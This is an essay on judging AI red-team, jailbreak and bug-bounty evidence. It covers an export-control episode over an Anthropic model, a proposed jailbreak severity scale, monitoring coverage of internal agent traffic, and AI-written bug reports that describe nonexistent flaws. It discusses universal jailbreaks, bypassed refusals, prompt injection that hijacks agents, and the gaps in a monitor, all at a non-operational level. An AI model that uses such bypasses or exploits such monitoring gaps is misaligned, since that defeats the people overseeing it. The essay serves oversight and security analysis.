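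A developer could object, with some justification, that this study was unfair to commercial products. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also studied the defences mostly one at a time, whereas companies such as OpenAI combine several. But adaptive attacks also matter for commercial models. In AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an automated system made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes that remained.

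FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its test because they cost too much to run at that scale. That was a reasonable choice for a minimum standard, and Timm and colleagues say that passing it does not make a model secure. Someone determined to misuse one model doesn't have to test the others, and may find the cost worthwhile. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that can produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

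### Why expert hours are more useful

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a measurement that is easier for a layperson to use. Expert red-teamers tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed ten minutes and an already public weakness for the earlier model, and over seven hours and a new jailbreak of their own for the later one. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a regulator can compare developers by how long a jailbreak took to find, but not by whether one was found.

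A red team that reports breaking in after seven hours has also shown that its test could find a weakness. A report of "no jailbreak found" doesn't show this, so the reader needs to know how the team performed on other systems and how many hours it spent trying.

The percentage of attacks a model blocks doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed, because that also depends on how many answers the attacker needs and how many tries they get. OpenAI reported that its later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who needs one answer from GPT-6 Astra, and has ten independent tries with an 8.5% chance each, would succeed about 59% of the time. An attacker who needs twenty answers in a row, with a new jailbreak for each, would almost never succeed. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that serious hacking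 takes dozens to hundreds of steps, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. The percentage also depends on which attacks OpenAI put in the set, and it leaves out the filters that surround the model.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) similarly criticizes success rates for ignoring how much effort an attack takes. It proposes estimating how likely an attacker is to get a first jailbreak within a given amount of time and number of attempts. A summary could then state, for example, that a skilled attacker has a 10% chance within two hours and a 50% chance within ten.

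Showing that one system is harder to break than another takes several trials, because a single time is a noisy measurement. If we assume for simplicity that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, and two teams attack equally strong systems, one team would take at least twice as long as the other about two times in three, just by luck. A gap of 40 times or more would occur by luck only about once in 20 comparisons. UK AISI's jump from ten minutes to seven hours therefore probably reflects better safeguards, as the institute believes, but if a developer's new model took twice as long to break, that is almost no evidence that it is more secure.

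A figure for expert hours means little without a description of the experts' skill and access. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice who finds a working jailbreak online can skip that work. The ten-minute result came from a public weakness, so it may be closer to what an ordinary user could achieve. Automation also reduces the hours, and testers who use it should report what they spent. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search with its tools costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

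### Would fuller reports help attackers?

When asked for more detail, developers often say that it would help attackers. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards because the full version contained information that attackers could use, and it did the same for GPT-6 Astra. This is a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold how many people tested the model, how long they spent, what access they had and how many times they succeeded, because those facts would be of little help to an attacker.

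Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published the number of jailbreaks and the estimated costs but left out operational details. They gave the full report to the developers before publication, and offer it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes and established security researchers. A legislator's office could use the public version, and a regulator's technical staff could check it against the full one.

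Even the numbers can help attackers if the models are named. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model may try others, and a public ranking would help that person choose. UK AISI avoided this problem by not naming the two models it compared, but as a result legislators can't tell which company improved. One compromise would be to give overseers the named figures in confidence and publish them after the developer has had time to respond. Secrecy does little to protect the weakest models, since an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could learn the same thing for less than $300.

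When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they routinely report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in September 2025 about adapting this practice to AI safeguards. It suits AI safeguards less well because fixing a reported jailbreak may leave similar ones open, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6. A developer could therefore keep claiming that it was too early to publish, so the delay needs a fixed end date.

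### What a usable summary contains

Developers and testers have no standard format for red-team results. The Frontier Model Forum admits that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, though some of that paper's authors sell red-teaming. Until a standard exists, an overseer can refuse to rely on a summary that leaves out any of the following:

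- the claim under test, the kinds of misuse the team tried, and the attacker it was imitating
- who the testers were, who paid them, and whether they have broken comparable systems before
- which version of the product they attacked, on what dates, with which safeguards switched on, and what they could see that an ordinary user could not
- how many hours each tester worked, what they spent on computing, and why they stopped
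- what counted as a success, who decided that, and whether they decided it before testing began
- how many attempts and successes there were for each kind of misuse, and the hours to the first success, or an upper bound if there were none
- whether the testers changed their attacks in response to the defences
- who judged the answers, and how often they were wrong
- what the developer changed afterwards, and whether the same team then attacked the new version
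- who controlled publication, whether the testers approved the wording, and how many other tests the developer has not published

OpenAI's paragraph about UK AISI covers several of these. It gives the testers' access, the kind of misuse, the repairs and UK AISI's expectation that further testing would find similar jailbreaks. The phrase "often within hours" is too vague, because two hours and twenty hours would suggest quite different attackers. The paragraph also leaves out how many people did the testing and what they counted as universal. A parliamentary committee could ask UK AISI for those three facts, which would not help anyone break the model.

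## What happened when officials acted on a jailbreak report?

In June 2026 US officials acted on a red-team result that the public could not read, and Anthropic switched off its two strongest models for almost three weeks. This was the first time Washington had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper published while the models were still offline.

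### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, mostly to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went on sale to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifiers failed, the public could get hacking help that Anthropic thought too dangerous to offer them.

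The evidence for the classifiers was mixed. Besides the 1,000-hour bug bounty, Anthropic cited outside red teams that had found no universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks. One partner had also sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. That result is weak evidence because the test used fixed attacks from public sources.

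UK AISI's result was more informative. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on launch day that the testers had a jailbreak for single questions "within a few hours of access". SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that after two more days they could sometimes carry it through several steps of a hacking task. So by the evening of June 9 it was public knowledge that experts could quickly get some harmful answers out of Fable 5. News of another bypass two days later should have surprised nobody, and the important question was how much the new one got out of the model.

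### From a phone call to an order

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent and also raised a concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. In another account, which a source gave to POLITICO, the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

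The White House and Anthropic agree that they talked on Friday and that Anthropic did not withdraw the model, but they agree on little else. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic denied any begging and said the administration gave the company a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls, argued that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and made no promise to take the model down.

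Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. Lutnick gave no basis for the restriction but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

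### What each side had in hand

That night, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that Lutnick had not explained the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also read a written report that it believed had prompted the order. It said the researchers had used the jailbreak to find a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

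On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This detail, which Anthropic had left out of its first statement, was the one most likely to alarm an official. Anthropic then reported that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the same flaws.

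The record contains much less evidence from the government. A White House official told POLITICO that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". That could mean that NSA staff repeated the attack or that someone there read a summary. The agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. An agency that already wanted the controls would probably have endorsed the findings whether they were serious or trivial, so its endorsement is only weak evidence that they were serious.

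Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the administration published neither the order nor its reasons. The closest thing to an official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order. Congress cannot tell from this whether anyone in government had tried the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter.

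CAISI tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the version Anthropic trained after the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI itself appears to have made no public statement. Its researchers probably did say something favourable, since Anthropic would have been foolish to misquote the department that had just released its products. But Anthropic chose which words to pass on, and it did not report the hours spent, the number of attempts or the success rate. If the verdict is accurate, it is also awkward for the administration, because officials had said they doubted the original safeguards.

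Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it does not share the details.

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had worked on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She thought Fable 5 had given them only the help that people defending software need every day, and wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

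Moussouris overstates her case about the word. By her own account, Fable 5 refused the researchers at first and they found a way around the refusal. Anthropic also calls the episode a bypass, though of a block it had deliberately made broad enough to catch some harmless requests along with harmful ones. Her description of what the report contains matters more. She had no obvious financial reason to slant it, since she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic picked her, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so her opposition to this order was predictable. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing the report with the method removed.

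### What a lay official could have asked that Friday

An official with no technical training could have asked whether the bypass was narrow or universal and understood the answer. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5 must always refuse, including ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and tools for sneaking out stolen data. The testers could have tried the same method on ten items from such a list and reported how many worked. Nobody in the administration has said publicly that the method worked on any of them. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos's abilities, which may have meant a great deal or very little.

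Asking what Fable 5 added beyond other models would have been just as useful. If a criminal can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model, withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody. This check was also quick. Anthropic said it had finished the check by Friday night, and a government tester could have repeated it with a rival's public product.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the report contained nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. The Amazon researchers' examples used known and planted flaws, which are the kind that many models can find. Those examples would have looked the same even if the bypass also let someone find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can see. To tell the difference, someone would have to use the bypass on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no unique abilities, but the only tests it describes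 used the examples in the report.

Officials should also have asked who had reproduced the result. Six companies called within 24 hours, which is strong corroboration only if each had found its own bypass. If five of them had only heard about Amazon's, their calls added almost no evidence. The administration has not named the other companies or said what they tested.

A repeatable test was a better way to judge the finding than speculation about who gained from the report. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which is a good reason to think that its researchers were honest. But the finding could still have been minor, because an honest researcher can report a small flaw and an alarmed listener can take it for a large one. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play the finding down. The administration was already in a dispute with the company,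 which it had labelled a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that this hostility raised "serious questions" about the motive (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

It is also puzzling that the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that model's hacking safeguards for its vetted users, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to restrict it. A fear that Mythos was reaching the wrong people would be a reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened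 export controls a couple of weeks earlier for a similar reason. The way the order ended also fits this explanation. On June 26, Lutnick cited "diversion risks" and let a list of approved organisations have Mythos 5 back, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). If Chinese access was the larger worry, Anthropic spent that Friday rebutting the wrong evidence. A legislator who judges the order only by the quality of Amazon's report may also be focusing on the wrong evidence.

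### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

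- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth is how many different hacking tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

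If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can go above that level, for example because the flaw will take a long time to fix, but not below it.

Nobody has published an official score for the Amazon finding, but the public accounts allow a rough one.

| Criterion | If Anthropic and Moussouris are right | If the administration is right |
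|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same help | High, because the bypass opened up Mythos-level hacking |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but one borderline kind of task | Unclear, since officials named no tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because people had to do several steps by hand | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Fairly high, because Amazon needed only two days | High, especially if other companies found it independently |
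| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

The whole dispute depends on capability gain. This is encouraging for a lay overseer, because testers can measure capability gain by giving the same task to several models. It also means that the rest of the assessment can't make up for a mistake about capability gain. Testers who tried a powerful technique only on easy flaws would record no gain, stop there, and rate the technique CJS-0.

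The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable, since the scale is supposed to measure added danger, but it means that a score needs a date and that a jailbreak can become less severe without the developer fixing anything.

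Four days before Anthropic's proposal, CNAS published a rival scale that rates a jailbreak by how universal it is, how deep it goes, what it unlocks and how far it can spread. Depth means whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that the model does by itself. Anthropic has no separate criterion for depth, although UK AISI described its own progress against Fable 5 in those terms. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and judge the severity. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to score them low, and the rule against lowering a score doesn't help if the original score was too low.

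In late November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft, and there is little public sign that any government has adopted it.

### Should officials have waited?

The case for acting quickly is stronger than Anthropic acknowledged. Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to those of a nuclear bomb, according to the senior White House official who spoke to POLITICO. Then a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success told them that the safeguards had a weakness, and Amodei would not commit to fixing it or pausing sales. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* suggests that Fable 5 was less risky than many freely available models, but still gives the administration "some benefit of the doubt" for these reasons. It adds that the ban was short. Officials can also reverse a shutdown, unlike a cyberattack on a bank.

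This can be put as a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that attackers can get something dangerous through the bypass, *H* the harm they would then do each day, and *C* the daily cost of a shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*

The harm has to be more than twice the cost at *p* = 50%, and more than 20 times the cost at *p* = 5%. On Friday afternoon, an official who had just heard from Jassy might reasonably have picked a high figure for *p*. But the comparison with weaker models was available within hours and should have lowered *p* sharply. Amazon had also not published its method, so attackers would have had to find it themselves. A pause of two or three days, while government testers checked the comparison, is much easier to defend than 18 days of controls.

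The ban caused considerable disruption during those 18 days. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was holding up defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Ma that the order may also make companies less willing to tell the government about weaknesses, and that developers might keep more of their models to themselves.

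Anthropic made a bad argument as well as good ones. It warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if officials meant to withdraw every model with a narrow jailbreak, since every model has some. But an administration official told Axios that the concern applied only to models at or above Mythos's level. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, however, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

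The settlement did not meet that demand, since Anthropic aimed its new classifier at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to disclose malicious use of these two models. According to Baran, Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back. The promises are probably more useful to an overseer than the classifier, because the government should learn of the next finding sooner and in more detail.

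However, they don't make the government explain itself. At the July hearing, Kessler told members that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary review process. S&P Global reported that Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Congress could let an agency suspend a model on incomplete evidence and still limit the damage from a mistake. It could require the agency to show the developer the evidence confidentially within a day, name who will try to reproduce the finding, and lift the order after a week unless the reproduction succeeds.

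## What do bug bounty and breach records say about a developer?

In June 2026, US officials restricted two models based on one jailbreak report. An overseer with more time can look at a developer's whole record of flaws outsiders have reported for money and break-ins and failures the company has admitted. These are easy to count, but the count depends on how hard people looked and how much the company disclosed, so a low number can come from good security or from a company that isn't paying attention.

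Suppose developer A has ten security incidents in a year, detects 80% of them, and discloses every one it detects. Developer B has twenty, detects 20%, and discloses half of those.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Detected | 8 | 4 |
| Disclosed | 8 | 2 |

B had twice as many incidents as A, but anyone who follows the news would think it four times safer. The number that reaches the public is

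disclosed = incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

and an overseer who knows only the disclosed number can't work back to the incidents.

Better monitoring can also make a developer's record look worse. If B improves its monitoring and starts to detect 60% of its incidents, it will disclose six the next year instead of two, although it is no less secure than before. A year with no disclosures is also weak evidence of good security. At B's original detection rate, each incident has a 10% chance of becoming public, so if the incidents are independent, B will have nothing to disclose in about one year in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A has half as many incidents but would almost never have such a year.

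A lay overseer can ask a developer how much of its own activity it monitors, and the company can answer with a number. Anthropic's August risk report gives some of these numbers, which rud.is lists. Automated monitors read every output from some common agent tools. For other internal tool-use traffic, the monitor that sees both the request and the response reads only 0.2%. It would catch an incident confined to a single exchange about one time in 500. If an incident ran over 100 exchanges, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking this monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. An overseer can learn more about B's kind of problem from this information than from any list of incidents.

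Outside researchers' findings allow a rough estimate of the share of its security problems that a company detects. Suppose independent researchers find ten problems, and the company had already recorded eight of them. The company probably detects about 80% of its problems, but with a sample of only ten, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The estimate also tends to be too high, because the company and the researchers are both more likely to find conspicuous problems.

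### What an unclaimed reward is worth

In a bug bounty, a developer pays people to find flaws in its system. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. Schechter argued that a market can reveal this cost to people who know nothing about the system. If a company offers $50,000 for every new flaw, anyone who can find one for less has a reason to do so and collect. Once the company has repaired everything reported and the reports stop, it can claim that breaking the system costs at least $50,000. RSA, a cryptography company, offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys, and Schechter thought this may have helped persuade the industry to adopt them.

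A buyer can also set an upper limit on the cost of breaking a rival's product. If a researcher will sell a working attack on it for $5,000, breaking it costs no more than that. FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs about $58 to find is an upper limit of this kind. Schechter suggested that a trusted third party should confirm such purchases, so that the buyer could prove the price without revealing the flaw to the rival. A government could also buy attacks itself. If it offered the same reward for the same kind of jailbreak in every developer's model, legislators would get comparable prices without having to understand the attacks.

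To avoid overpaying, Schechter proposed starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the price of the latest flaw is close to the current cost of finding one. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treated this scheme as an auction and used auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to cheat.

The floor holds only under conditions Schechter spelled out. The company has to pay for every distinct flaw, fix all the ones it knows about, and accept anonymous reports. Without anonymous reports, a middleman who bought a flaw cheaply elsewhere couldn't resell it to the company. AI developers' bounties meet few of these conditions.

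### What AI developers pay for

In April 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a winner to write one prompt that got answers to all five of the company's test questions, in a fresh chat, without setting off moderation. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. If nobody won, that would be some evidence about those five questions in that application, but very little about the same model in a chat window or inside another company's product.

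OpenAI offered the $25,000 only for the first full success, with smaller awards at its discretion. This lowers the minimum cost of finding a jailbreak that we can infer from an unclaimed reward. Someone who expects four equally good rivals has a one-in-five chance of being first, so the prize is worth about $5,000 to them and they won't start a search that will probably cost $10,000. If everyone makes the same guess, the reward stays unclaimed even though a jailbreak costs less than half of it to find.

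In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since July 27 it has covered only GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Vetting makes sense when a successful entry is a method for extracting dangerous biological information, but it also means fewer people search for one. The non-disclosure agreement is a bigger problem for an overseer, because a researcher who disagrees with OpenAI about whether an attack counted may not be free to say so, and those who failed may not be free to say how little time they spent. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement whether anyone had won the old reward. It may have raised the reward because nobody had, which would be encouraging, or because too few people had tried. A committee could ask how many people OpenAI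 accepted, how many submitted anything, and how much it has paid out.

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, launched in March. OpenAI (2026) pays for attacks in which someone plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works a third of the time would not qualify, although a real attacker could try again. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

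Anthropic similarly limits its public security bounty to its infrastructure and code, and asks people who find jailbreaks to email them instead. An earlier Anthropic bounty paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers. That is a good time to look for them because the company can make repairs before launch. When Fable 5 came back on sale, Anthropic opened a separate programme for hacking jailbreaks and promised that a team would monitor the main submission channels around the clock. It reported on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the new programme could not have produced any results by then.

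Rewards also have to compete with what a finder could get elsewhere. Apple offers $2 million for an attack equivalent to sophisticated mercenary spyware, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). If a reward that size went unclaimed, an overseer would have good evidence that such attacks are hard to find, since few buyers would pay more. An unclaimed $7,500 reward from OpenAI would be much weaker evidence about its agents, because a hijacked agent can leak whatever its user has given it access to, and a thief might value that more highly.

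Google has published more results than either company. It set up a dedicated bounty for AI products in 2025, and at an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo that April it received over 70 reports about AI and paid out over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Across all its programmes that year, it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers. Google got the Tokyo reports by inviting skilled people and paying them an average of more than $5,000 a report. Judged by the number of reports alone, it would look much worse than a company that held no event and so received none.

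Some people who find flaws have no programme to report to, or fear legal trouble if they do. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a system that passes each report on to every developer it may affect. Sharing reports is especially useful for jailbreaks, because one technique often works on several companies' models. Existing legal protection is patchy. HackerOne, which runs bounties for others, offers a "gold standard" promise that good-faith researchers won't face legal action, and a separate promise for AI research. An older Anthropic disclosure programme had the general promise, but its entry for the AI one was blank. In its current security bounty, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, so it decides whether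 to protect people whose reports may embarrass it.

### AI-written reports

In 2026, the number of bug reports was no longer comparable with the number a year earlier. Curl is a small, widely used program for moving data across the internet. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended its paid bounty at the start of February after what he called an "explosion in AI slop reports" (quoted in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). People were using AI to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist, and volunteers had to disprove each one.

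By late April most of the junk reports to curl had stopped, but the volume remained high. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI help, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), he put the rate of reports at four to five times that of 2024. At the same share, that means four to five times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg expected to publish close to 50 in 2026. People had better tools for searching curl's code, which almost certainly did not become four times worse in two years. An overseer who saw only the number of vulnerabilities would have wrongly concluded that one of the more conscientious projects in software had become much less secure.

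Other bounty programs also kept receiving junk reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform that counts OpenAI among its clients, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and Computing reports that most were false or poor. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out over $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting submissions because AI was finding flaws faster than volunteers could repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, which may delay credible ones (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After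 AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software and promised an update in early 2027. Garland reports that the vast majority of the automated submissions Google received were invalid.

Money may explain why junk reports stopped at curl but not at Google. Curl no longer paid for reports, so people had less reason to submit guesses, while Google was offering up to $31,337. Better AI models can't be the whole explanation, because Google was still receiving junk six months after it had stopped at curl.

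Overseers can compare a company's bounty figures for 2025 and 2026 only if its rules stayed the same. Fewer reports this year may only mean that the company closed its submission form. A suspended bounty also can't establish a lower bound on anything.

An unclaimed reward becomes weaker evidence of security as finding flaws gets cheaper. Google has cut what it pays for many Chrome flaws while raising some Android rewards, and SecurityWeek connects the changes to AI tools that have made flaws easier to find. Google still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome. If AI has halved the cost of finding a kind of flaw, a $10,000 reward that nobody claimed in 2025 is little evidence that the system would survive a $10,000 search today.

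Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, is more optimistic and thinks AI makes bounty programmes stronger. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, she said that the company's payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026. The number of HackerOne programmes that cover AI products doubled in two years, and valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%. If both figures cover the same two years, the average programme now receives about 1.6 times as many valid AI reports as before, which could reflect better searching at least as easily as worse products. Sprague has a commercial reason to praise bounty programmes, but she also expects routine flaws to pay less, which is unlikely to attract researchers.

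### Can outsiders predict the next breach?

Breach records would be more useful if they helped predict future breaches. In the best-known test, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast break-ins using only information visible from outside an organisation's network. They collected 258 measurements per organisation. Some were signs of poor maintenance, such as websites with invalid security certificates. Others recorded how much spam, phishing and hostile scanning came from the organisation's computers, which suggests that attackers already controlled some of them. They combined these measurements with reports of more than 1,000 incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, training a program on the earlier incidents and testing it on the later ones.

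The program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to report an incident and 10% of those that didn't. It was about as accurate forecasting up to a year ahead as a month ahead. It would have caught four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 and narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target, which attackers entered through a contractor.

Because breaches are rare, most of the organisations flagged at these error rates would not be breached. If 100 out of 10,000 organisations will have a breach, the program flags 90 of them and 990 of the other 9,900, so a flagged organisation has only about an 8% chance of being breached. At a stricter setting, the program caught 88% of the victims and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, which raises the chance to 18%. Both figures are generous, because the example assumes that 1% of organisations are breached, while the study had fewer than a thousand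 known victims among nearly three million organisations. A regulator could reasonably use such a score to decide whom to inspect first, but not to punish anyone.

Liu and colleagues believe that incidents are "vastly under reported". If they are right, some of their false alarms may have been real breaches that nobody disclosed. They also trained the program to predict *reported* breaches, so it would have rated a company like developer B as having few problems.

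Liu and colleagues found that, in measurements of spam and other hostile traffic, how long the bad spells lasted and how often they came back mattered about twice as much as how bad they were. Victims tended to be slow to clean up. The researchers suspect this is because people and procedures change more slowly than threats do. The finding about speed is the most useful one for a lay overseer, who can ask how long a company takes to fix problems without knowing what the problems were.

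The method is unlikely to work as well on AI developers. Many of the incidents in the study were attacks on websites, which have little to do with stealing model weights, and there are too few large AI developers to test a forecast on them. Most breaches are also small while a few are enormous, so a record of small incidents can show that a company is careless but not how bad its worst breach would be. The method may be more useful for checking a developer's suppliers. It would have rated JP Morgan's hosting company as very risky before the bank's 2014 breach, and AI developers depend on many such firms.

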